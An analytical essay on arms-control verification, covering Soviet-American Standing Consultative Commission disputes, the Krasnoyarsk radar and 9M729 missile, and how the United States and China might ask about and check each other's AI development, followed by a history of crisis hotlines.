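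**Shelters over American silos.** In this case the Soviets raised the question. American crews had used shelters of up to 700 square feet to keep bad weather out of their silos. From 1973 they used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which covered four to twelve silos at a time for ten days to four weeks each. The Soviets called this concealment. Washington denied it, but reduced the shelters by almost half in early 1977. After the Soviets said they still could not see properly, the Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The Americans did not have to admit breaking a rule before uncovering their silos, and neither did the Soviets in the case of the net.

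**Late dismantling.** The Soviets had to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976 to offset new ones on submarines, but they were late with 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans could ask, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no more sea trials of replacement submarines until then. According to the State Department, they kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson reported that the work continued until October. The department conceded only "minor procedural discrepancies" and said the launchers could no longer fire missiles. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear Soviet violation of the SCC's procedures he knew of.

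An earlier exchange shows why the required notifications were useful. In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the level at which they had to start dismantling old ones. The Soviets reported 23, and the Americans checked and found that 23 was correct.

The table lists the less important questions.

| Asked by | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
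| United States | Had the Soviets dismantled surplus test launchers as completely as they reported? | Not in the State Department's report | The Americans asked for more accurate notifications |
| United States | Did a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula create an undeclared ABM test range? | A range with a radar already existed there in 1972 | Both sides agreed on which two Soviet test ranges counted |
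| Soviet Union | Could the Americans reactivate 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers? | They were obsolete and hard to restore | Discussion ended in 1975; SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet Union | Was a new radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, part of a missile defence? | No; it was for verification, early warning and tracking objects in space | The Americans believed they had removed the concern |
| Soviet Union | Had the Americans properly dismantled their unfinished ABM site in Montana? | They showed photographs from before and after | Apparently settled |
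| Soviet Union | Did new early-warning radars prepare the United States for a nationwide defence? | No; the Americans supplied technical details | The Soviets "took note" |

In a written answer to Senator Charles Percy, Buchheim said that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. This is a little generous, because the SS-19 stayed in its silos. But the SCC did more than record complaints. The best evidence is the change in the shelters, which the Americans said they had made because of the Soviet questions. However, most of these corrections required little sacrifice, and relations between the two countries were better than they would be a few years later.

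### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

An early-warning radar detects incoming missiles, but a powerful enough one can also help guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a government that already had several deep inside the country could set up a nationwide defence much faster. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Another provision exempted large radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviet radar at Pechora was legal because it stood on the periphery and faced outward, according to the CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora*.

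In 1983 American satellites photographed a similar radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It faced north-east, where the border was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. An American intelligence report in the CIA's archive estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. National technical means could therefore miss even a very large building for a long time.

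The Soviets said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. The intelligence report assessed it as an early-warning radar, which was illegal at that inland location. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* went further and argued that the radar could direct a battle against incoming missiles, but the American case did not depend on this claim. The physicist Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, later called the radar a clear violation but said it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site largely to avoid the cost of building in the Arctic.

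The SCC discussed the radar without result. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to stop construction until the two sides had settled the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless", according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The report quoted from these exchanges, but a spokesman for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency declined to comment because such exchanges were confidential.

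Reagan then took the dispute to Gorbachev, raising Soviet violations at their meetings in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT limits on offensive weapons, mainly because of Soviet violations. The Soviets asked for a special SCC session, which the Americans attended in July. The United States promised not to deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly, and invited Moscow to show similar restraint, but Moscow declined. Early in 1987 Reagan noted that the Soviets had still done nothing to correct the violation at Krasnoyarsk, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

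Soviet officials replied with accusations of their own. The internal Soviet paper *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* answers the charge over Krasnoyarsk by pointing to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Moscow also objected to an American radar at Fylingdales in England. These complaints were stronger than the one about the old Atlas launchers, since the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's own territory. The Americans answered that they were only modernising stations that had existed before the treaty.

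In July 1988 Powell told Reagan in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that his advisers were divided over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. That month Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He no longer mentioned Thule or Fylingdales, but he still denied that the radar violated the treaty.

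Karpov, who had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner on the SCC, was now dealing with the Krasnoyarsk radar outside the commission. At breakfast in a New York hotel that September, he asked William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency, about turning the site into an international centre for space science. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988) shows that Burns was mainly interested in getting rid of the radar. Nitze and Timbie's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* records that Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had discussed several possible solutions. One was for the Soviets to dismantle the radar and the Americans to express satisfaction with the ABM Treaty without making any new commitment to it.

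By then the SCC played only a minor role. Its founding memorandum required two sessions a year, but the Americans argued in 1988 that the five-year review of the ABM Treaty made the second session unnecessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the Americans in Wyoming that Moscow would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station violated the treaty, and said that the country's leaders had not learned the whole truth about it at once. His claim is plausible, since the armed forces had started the project under an earlier leadership, though it was also convenient after years of denials. In 1993 an American presidential report, which Hafemeister summarises, mentioned a plan to turn the site into a furniture factory.

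The SCC's contribution was small. Its members put the American complaint and the Soviet denial on record early and gave both governments a place to discuss the consequences in July 1986. But Starodubov could not concede anything Moscow had not authorised. A new Soviet leadership that wanted further arms agreements made the admission, after Washington had said it could not conclude a strategic weapons agreement while the radar stood.

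### The charge that the SCC buried violations

Reagan's officials distrusted the SCC from the start. A file list from the Reagan Library shows that in the administration's first months, Secretary of State Alexander Haig and national security adviser Richard Allen each sent Reagan a memorandum about postponing a session. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission throughout Reagan's first term, and that public accusations made useful discussion in Geneva harder. The meetings continued, however, and by 1986 the SCC had held 28 regular sessions, or about two a year.

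The best-known attack on the SCC came from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. In a memorandum to Reagan that reached the newspapers just before the Geneva summit of November 1985, he compared it to a carpet under which the Soviets' violations had been swept. Weinberger preferred military responses. The second part of *Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan* proposed measures, three of which would themselves have broken the SALT limits, and estimated their cost at around $500 million.

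Former commissioners and scholars conceded that the SCC had failed on Krasnoyarsk but disagreed about why. Graybeal and Krepon (1988) wrote in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* that the commission had not satisfactorily resolved such problems, and looked for ways to improve it. Buchheim and the political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose view Everard reports, blamed policymakers above the SCC. Gloria Duffy, an arms control scholar whom he also quotes, pointed out that the two governments had used only a small part of the commission's mandate. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise argued that the commission could succeed only if both countries' leaders wanted a solution.

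Weinberger's comparison is misleading if it means that the SCC hid violations. Reagan sent Congress four reports on the subject in three years, and newspapers covered Krasnoyarsk in detail. A fairer criticism is that repeated discussion could be mistaken for action. But the administration had not agreed on an alternative. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, in 1985 the Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted Moscow to clear up old charges before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Reagan gave up the SALT limits the next year, but the radar remained in place.

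Some of the American charges were also wrong, so a commission that endorsed all of them would have endorsed mistakes. American agencies split three to three on whether Soviet underground explosions had exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which was outside the SCC's remit. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that State, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable. Reagan sided with the other three agencies in 1987, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990.

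### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At first its Special Verification Commission dealt with questions much like those of the 1970s. For example, the Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in ways the treaty did not allow, though they had notified the Americans each time. They changed the practice after discussions in the commission, according to the presidential report that Hafemeister excerpts. The two countries were then destroying all their missiles of this kind and inspecting each other's sites.

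The last inspections took place in 2001. In 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, a year after raising the matter privately. Moscow denied the charge and asked for details. It also made countercharges, chiefly that American interceptor launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute.

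For years American officials did not publicly identify the missile. Late in 2017 they gave its Russian designation, 9M729. Moscow then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was less than 500 kilometres. A year later Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how he thought the Russians had disguised the tests. They had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Coats said the two sets of tests together had allowed Russia to develop a prohibited missile.

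In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed foreign military attachés and journalists what it said were the missile's container and launcher. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. To prove their case in public, they would have had to release tracking data from the test flights, which would probably have shown the Russians how well American sensors worked. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

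The 9M729 dispute was harder to resolve than the one over Krasnoyarsk. Satellite photographs showed where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, and the ABM Treaty had rules about both. Three American congressmen also visited the site in 1987. A missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, which are inside it and don't show up in photographs. But better evidence might not have been enough. Russian leaders had complained for years that the INF Treaty denied them missiles that some of their neighbours possessed, so they had a motive to keep the 9M729 whatever the Americans could prove.

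### What made a question useful

A question was most likely to lead to a correction when it rested on a written obligation, the side asking had its own evidence and could show enough of it, and the other government was willing to correct itself. The table applies these conditions to five of the cases.

| Case | Written obligation | Independent evidence | Evidence that the asker could show | Willingness to correct | Result |
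|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Soviet dismantling, 1976 | Yes, with a deadline | Yes | Yes, but the Soviets admitted it first | Yes | Work finished late |
| American silo shelters | Yes, though both sides read it differently | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stages | Shelters removed by 1979 |
| SS-19 missile | No, only an American statement | Yes | Of little use, since the dispute was over a definition | No | Missile stayed |
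| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until 1989 | Admission and dismantling |
| 9M729 missile | Yes | Yes, according to Washington | Very little in public | No | Treaty ended |

A written obligation can be too precise. Graybeal thought numerical limits on testing "in an ABM mode" would have helped the Soviets design their tests around them, while general wording let the Americans challenge anything suspicious. But general wording also gives the accused government room to argue. A four-month deadline or a rule about where a radar may stand leaves less to argue about, and satellites can check compliance with both.

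The second and third conditions are in tension. Graybeal believed that Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence was one of the best deterrents to cheating, so he wanted to reveal as little as possible. He knew of no question that this secrecy had prevented the Americans from raising, because they could usually describe an activity without explaining how they had detected it. That worked when the other side already knew what it had built and was prepared to discuss it. If the other side denied everything, its critics needed evidence that allies and the public could judge, but most of the evidence about the 9M729 was secret.

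A government's willingness to make a correction depends partly on how expensive and how public it would be. The Soviets could remove a net from a silo in private and at little expense, while still insisting that they had broken no rule. Dismantling the radar meant writing off years of construction and accepting that the world would notice. Confidential meetings can spare a government some embarrassment over a small correction, but they could do little to make dismantling the radar easier.

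## What one government could ask another about its AI, and check

An American or Chinese official asking about the other country's AI would usually have no written obligation to cite, because neither government has publicly promised the other that it would test, limit or even declare any AI model.

### Promises concrete enough to ask about

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the September agreement, lists only the dialogue and the incident channel as commitments on AI. A Chinese official could therefore ask why the November exchange had not taken place or who answers the incident channel at night, but not why an American company had released a model without testing it, since no text requires a test.

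*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that governments might one day want to check, including a requirement to test frontier models regularly for risks to international security. It covers only rules about measurable properties of a model, its data or its code, so a promise to "develop AI responsibly" would not qualify. The paper also warns that if a rule measures the wrong thing, a government can follow it exactly without making anyone safer.

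The table gives some obligations specific enough to ask about.

| Possible obligation | A question it would allow | In a public US-China text by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release | Did anybody test whether this model can break into networks? | No; Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| Give notice of very large training runs | Did this data centre train a model above the agreed size last spring? | No |
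| Protect model weights from theft | How did a criminal group get a company's unreleased model? | No |
| Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Has any new system removed a human decision? | Yes, as a principle that both presidents affirmed in November 2024 |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Did a person approve this attack? | No; only in Bessent's account |
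| Report serious AI incidents | Why did you not tell us about this one? | In part; a channel, but no list of incidents |

The promise about nuclear weapons is the clearest in the table, but also one of the hardest to check. Satellites cannot show whether a launch order passes through a person or a program, and neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

### What outsiders can see

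Large data centres are the easiest part of the AI industry to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A facility of this size can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it recognisable, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller facilities are harder to identify. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling machines as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

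These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government that tried hard could conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A photograph also doesn't show what the chips are doing, and a company can use the same chips to train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

Electricity records would reveal more. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, the most that two of the agreements proposed by researchers would allow. To finish within two years, a developer would need about 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes use. Parshall assumes that a developer would have to hide this load at an industrial site that uses at least five times as much power, and finds only about fifty such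 sites in the United States. A developer could instead spread the work over hundreds of small sites, but even a site with 16 chips draws as much power as about 20 households, day and night. In British Columbia, the electricity company BC Hydro searched for loads of roughly this size to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

BC Hydro was checking its own grid, however. American and Chinese analysts have no meters on each other's power lines, so electricity data would mainly help each government police its own companies, unless the two agreed to exchange it.

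Chips are easier to count at the factory than to find afterwards. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory used with them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres.

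Governments and companies could introduce some of this tracking in about a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. But Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks to enforce American export controls, so Chinese officials are likely to see them as part of the policy they object to. The checks would also cover less of China's computing power as it replaces imported chips with its own. Bessent said in November that the Chinese were trying to "build out their own chip stack", according to AsiaOne, though he thought they were many years behind.

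A model is easy to examine if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and test it as often as they like. A foreign government can also test a closed model through its public website, but the results are less reliable. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved model. Tests also don't show why a model behaves as it does. If a model helps a tester write a program for a cyberattack, its developer may have built poor safeguards, or somebody may have removed good ones later.

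Attacks also provide evidence, but it is less useful. The developer may have account records if a hacker used its online service, but it won't have them if the hacker downloaded the weights and ran the model on a private computer. Even proof that a Chinese model carried out an attack wouldn't show that anyone in China had ordered it. In the remarks AsiaOne reported, Bessent complained about Chinese models in cyberattacks but named no incident, and a Chinese official would need at least a date and a model to investigate.

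### What stays inside the companies

A company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. During that time outsiders might notice the data centre, but they could not test the model. They would also miss a government's private use of a model, for instance in a hacking operation.

Training methods are harder still to observe. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and developers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. But a satellite photograph would not show which idea the researchers were testing.

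Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that could detect a harmful outcome in advance. That is a little too pessimistic about open-weight models, since two governments can run the same test on the same file. But a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

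Baker and colleagues describe six ways one government could check on another's AI. Three depend on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. In 2025 they expected that determined governments could defeat all three until engineers made substantial progress. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could use these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff carefully. Scher's list of 28 possible measures also includes sting operations and resident auditors, but it is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing accepting these from each other in the near future.

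### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Inspectors could solve many of these problems if governments let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments usually refuse because someone who can see whether a state is cheating can often see other things too, such as the weak points of a military base. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

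Coe and Vaynman express this as a model in which one state might secretly break a limit and another watches it. A deal has to satisfy both. In a simplified version, which ignores the discounting of future benefits and fixes each state's share of the gains, the watched state keeps its promise if

[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that secret work succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that the other state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. R is the value of the deal to the watched state, G is what that state would gain from success compared with having no deal, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends if the work succeeds and becomes known or if the other state detects it first.

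The watching state must also prefer the deal to exploiting what it has learned. If its discoveries are worth E and it would lose L by ending the deal, E must not exceed L. More thorough monitoring raises d, which helps deter cheating, but also raises E.

Suppose that two states agree to cap the size of AI models. All the numbers in this example are invented. Secret work costs 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 100, and the deal is worth 30 to the watched state. The right side of the condition is then 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18, and d must be at least 0.5. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 to the watching state, and that inspections expose secrets worth 50 × d, such as a company's training methods. The watching state will be tempted to break the deal once d exceeds 0.4. No level of inspection suits both states, so they make no deal. If engineers could halve the value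 of the exposed secrets to 25 × d, the upper limit would rise to 0.8, and any level from 0.5 to 0.8 would work.

A more modest promise can have the same effect. If the two states only had to give notice of large training runs, a secret run might bring 60 instead of 100. The required d would fall to about 0.17, well below 0.4, so even the original inspections would be acceptable. This generously assumes that both states value notice as much as a cap. If each valued it only half as much, the deal would fail again.

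Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines a similar bargain in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before starting it. Daley thinks both might accept this if neither expected a lead in AI to last. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from being first would have little reason to tell its rival how close it was.

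Daley also draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study technology with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have little around them worth spying on. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Inspectors have to look closely to find a violation there, and they can do a lot of damage by exposing those secrets.

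Daley puts training clusters somewhere between silos and fermenters. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. Models are probably closer to fermenters, since a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. A government may therefore find it easier to ask what a company did, such as whether it ran a test, than for proof that no dangerous model exists.

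Better technology may not remove the conflict. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reports little beyond whether a state is complying, and that lets the inspected state check what the equipment has recorded. In the invented example, this would be one way to halve the leak. But nobody has shown that such filtering works against a capable government. A long series of harmless-looking reports could still reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if the other side analyses them with AI.

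Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they would accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, and neither came from a technical expert. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly call the whole agreement unverifiable because monitors might miss the smallest training runs.

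### An imagined question about an open-weight model

Everything in this example is invented. Suppose that by 2028 both governments have promised to make their companies test every new frontier model before release for the ability to break into networks, and to answer questions about these tests within 30 days. Their specialists have agreed on a test and will count a model as dangerous if it takes over the test network in at least a quarter of its attempts. A Chinese company then publishes the weights of a new model.

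American government testers download the model and run the test 20 times, and the model takes over the network in nine of the runs. A model exactly at the threshold would do this well only about 4 per cent of the time, so the testers are fairly confident that this one is above it.

They have not yet shown that anybody broke a promise. The Chinese government promised a test, and the company may have tested the model, seen the danger and released the model anyway. The American delegation should therefore ask whether anyone tested this version before release and, if so, when, under what conditions and with what result. If it asked why China had released a cyberweapon, it would probably get a denial and learn nothing about the test.

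The Americans then show their evidence. They identify the exact model with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. They also hand over the test conditions, the number of attempts and the score, but not the prompts and software that brought out the model's hacking ability. This is more than Washington was willing to show in public about the 9M729 missile. The Americans can share more here because the most important evidence is a file that anyone can download. Chinese testers can run the agreed test on the same file.

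| Possible answer | What the Americans could check | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the model and it scored below the threshold | Whether the same file gives a low score under the stated conditions | Specialists compare the two tests |
| The company tested it, saw a high score and released it | Whether the promise covered only testing | The governments discuss a rule about release |
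| Nobody tested it | Little, but the admission is enough | A late test, and perhaps a penalty for the company |
| The rule did not cover this model | Size and origin of the file; training costs only roughly | The governments clarify the definition |
| Somebody modified the model after release | Whether the fingerprint matches the company's original file | The Americans withdraw the question or test the original |
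| Beijing does not comment on private companies | Nothing | The Americans repeat the question or publish it |

The process could stall before the first answer, because Chinese officials would need the company's test records. If no law required the company to keep those records, it might not have any to send. American officials would face the same problem if Beijing asked about an American model.

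Even if the records existed, the two sides could disagree about the result. Suppose the Chinese testers had recorded only two successes in 20 attempts. They might have used weaker prompts, by mistake or because they wanted a low score. Since the Americans would not hand over their own prompts, the specialists could only compare how much time and computing power each team had used.

An official could also write a test report after receiving the question and backdate it. An easy safeguard would be for the company to compute a digital fingerprint of its test report before every release, and for its government to give only that fingerprint to the other side. If the other side later asked a question, the company would produce the report, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. This would prove that the report existed before the release, but not that the testers had been careful.

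Even a cooperative government could not fully correct the mistake. The Soviets could take a net off a silo, but a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Beijing could still make the company test its next model properly and warn the owners of vulnerable networks. Those owners could not wait up to six months for the next meeting, so the government asking the question would have to send it at once through another channel.

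Chinese officials might also suspect that American officials were asking about a Chinese product to scare away its customers. American officials could reduce that suspicion by asking in private and showing that they applied the same test to American models.

The arrangement would be uneven in any case. A Chinese tester who had concerns about a closed American model could not download it, and the Americans could dispute any result obtained through a website. Companies that publish their weights would therefore face most of the questions, even though their competitors might have more dangerous models in private. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to closed models under agreed conditions.

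### Asking without being able to check

A supporter of these questions could reply that they are useful even when nobody can verify the answers. Some violations are mistakes, and a government may not know what one of its companies has done until another government asks. A direct question also forces officials to find out and commit to an answer. If they lie, someone may later contradict them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so lying about such a model would be risky if many of those people knew the truth.

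The reply is right about mistakes but weaker about deliberate cheating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American official is 90 per cent sure that Beijing is keeping a promise. An honest government would give a satisfactory answer 95 per cent of the time, and a cheating one 80 per cent of the time. After a satisfactory answer, the official should be about 91 per cent sure, a gain that hardly justifies a meeting. If the answer had to include something hard to fake, so that a cheating government could satisfy the official only 20 per cent of the time, a satisfactory answer would raise the official's confidence to about 98 per cent.

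The Soviet-American commission offers less support than it may seem to for asking questions whose answers can't be verified. Its members could not inspect anything, but they usually asked about things that satellites had already photographed, and satellites could often confirm whether the activity had stopped. A government asking about a secret AI model would have no comparable evidence to start from and no comparable way to check the answer. The question could also do harm by revealing what that government had noticed, or by drawing a false answer that led it to relax.

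Asking questions whose answers cannot be verified makes most sense where both governments would want to fix the problem anyway. If criminals stole a model's weights, for example, the company's government would have its own reasons to investigate. On the nuclear weapons pledge, one government could at least ask the other whether "human control" allows an AI system to recommend a launch, to find out whether both sides understand the term in the same way. The answer would not prove that either side kept the pledge, but it would give later officials a specific statement to ask about.

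## Crisis channels and the planned AI incident channel

If an American AI model broke into a Chinese power company's network, the officials who could explain it might not be due to meet for months, so they would need a crisis channel. People use the word "hotline" for three kinds of crisis channel that work quite differently.

| Channel | Who uses it | What it normally carries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
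| Leaders' line | Heads of government, in an emergency | Test messages | Washington-Moscow link, 1963 |
| Notification centre | Duty officers, at all hours | Standard notices that agreements require | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 |
| Commanders' line | Defence ministers and senior officers | Calls that one side requests | US-China defence telephone link, 2008 |

The September 2026 texts promise only a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which could be any of these. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likened it to a nuclear hotline, which usually means a leaders' line. For most AI incidents, a notification centre would probably be more useful.

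### The leaders' line in the 1967 war

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to write to each other through slow diplomatic channels. The Soviet ambassador remembered giving his telegrams to a messenger and praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (quoted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

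The two governments opened a direct link on 30 August 1963. They chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because on a telephone leaders might lose their tempers or a translator might make a mistake, according to Simon and Simon (2017), *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Operators on both sides tested the link every hour. The Americans often sent trivia such as baseball scores, and the Soviets preferred passages from classic Russian literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

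For almost four years, the link carried little apart from a notice of Kennedy's assassination. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, the day Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. By 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had exchanged 20 messages.

The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken this for an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson used the link to explain what the aircraft were doing. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first heard of the incident from this message. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had.

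Two days later, Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria, a Soviet ally. Kosygin used the same link to warn that unless they stopped, Moscow would take all necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the American ones were calm. The crisis eased that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

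The link was often faster than the governments using it. The Soviet leadership seems to have settled the text of one message by about 3 a.m. on 6 June but did not send it for another ten hours. By the time Johnson's answer reached Moscow, the two countries' ambassadors were already negotiating at the United Nations, and the American had to tell his Soviet colleague what the answer said. On 10 June, a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out informally how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a very fast link can lead leaders to decide before information arrives from slower sources.

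The link also went unused for more than three weeks before the war, while Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Miller describes a hotline as a conduit whose messages can calm a crisis or inflame it. He quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who recalled using the link during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

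### The centres that send notices every day

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed American and Soviet centres that would watch day and night for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The staff would also have discussed nuclear doctrine and stayed in touch if terrorists threatened to use a nuclear weapon. The agreement of September 1987 was more modest. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), American negotiators had suggested several roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on nuclear matters only. The State Department and the Soviet defence ministry each opened an office to exchange the notices that treaties required, such as the date of a missile test.

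This narrow task proved easy to extend. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, under two agreements. By 2023 it served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners. Its director's figures for 2022 add up to about 5,000 notices, or 14 a day. Time magazine reported that a handful of officers were on duty at any given time, in a room at the State Department. Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours, messages to Russia travel by both satellite and undersea cable, and the centre has two backup sites.

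The centre was most valuable on 11 September 2001. The United States had put its forces on higher alert, which Russian officers might have taken for preparations to attack. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

Cyber incidents have been a much smaller part of its work. Washington and Moscow began exchanging cyber notices through the centres in 2013. The American centre also gives members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe information about who was behind a cyberattack, and first did so in 2020 after hackers compromised software from the company SolarWinds. From 2017 to 2022 it handled only 26 cyber notices of both kinds, compared with 12,892 notices under New START. The equipment can carry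 a warning about a hacked network, but 26 notices are too few to show that governments want to send such warnings to a rival.

### Whether routine traffic makes a line more reliable

Until someone tries to use it, a broken line looks the same as a quiet one. Suppose that faults occur at random, λ times a year on average, that only a test reveals them, and that technicians then repair them at once. If T is the time between tests, in years, the share of time in which the line is broken without anyone knowing is

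1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

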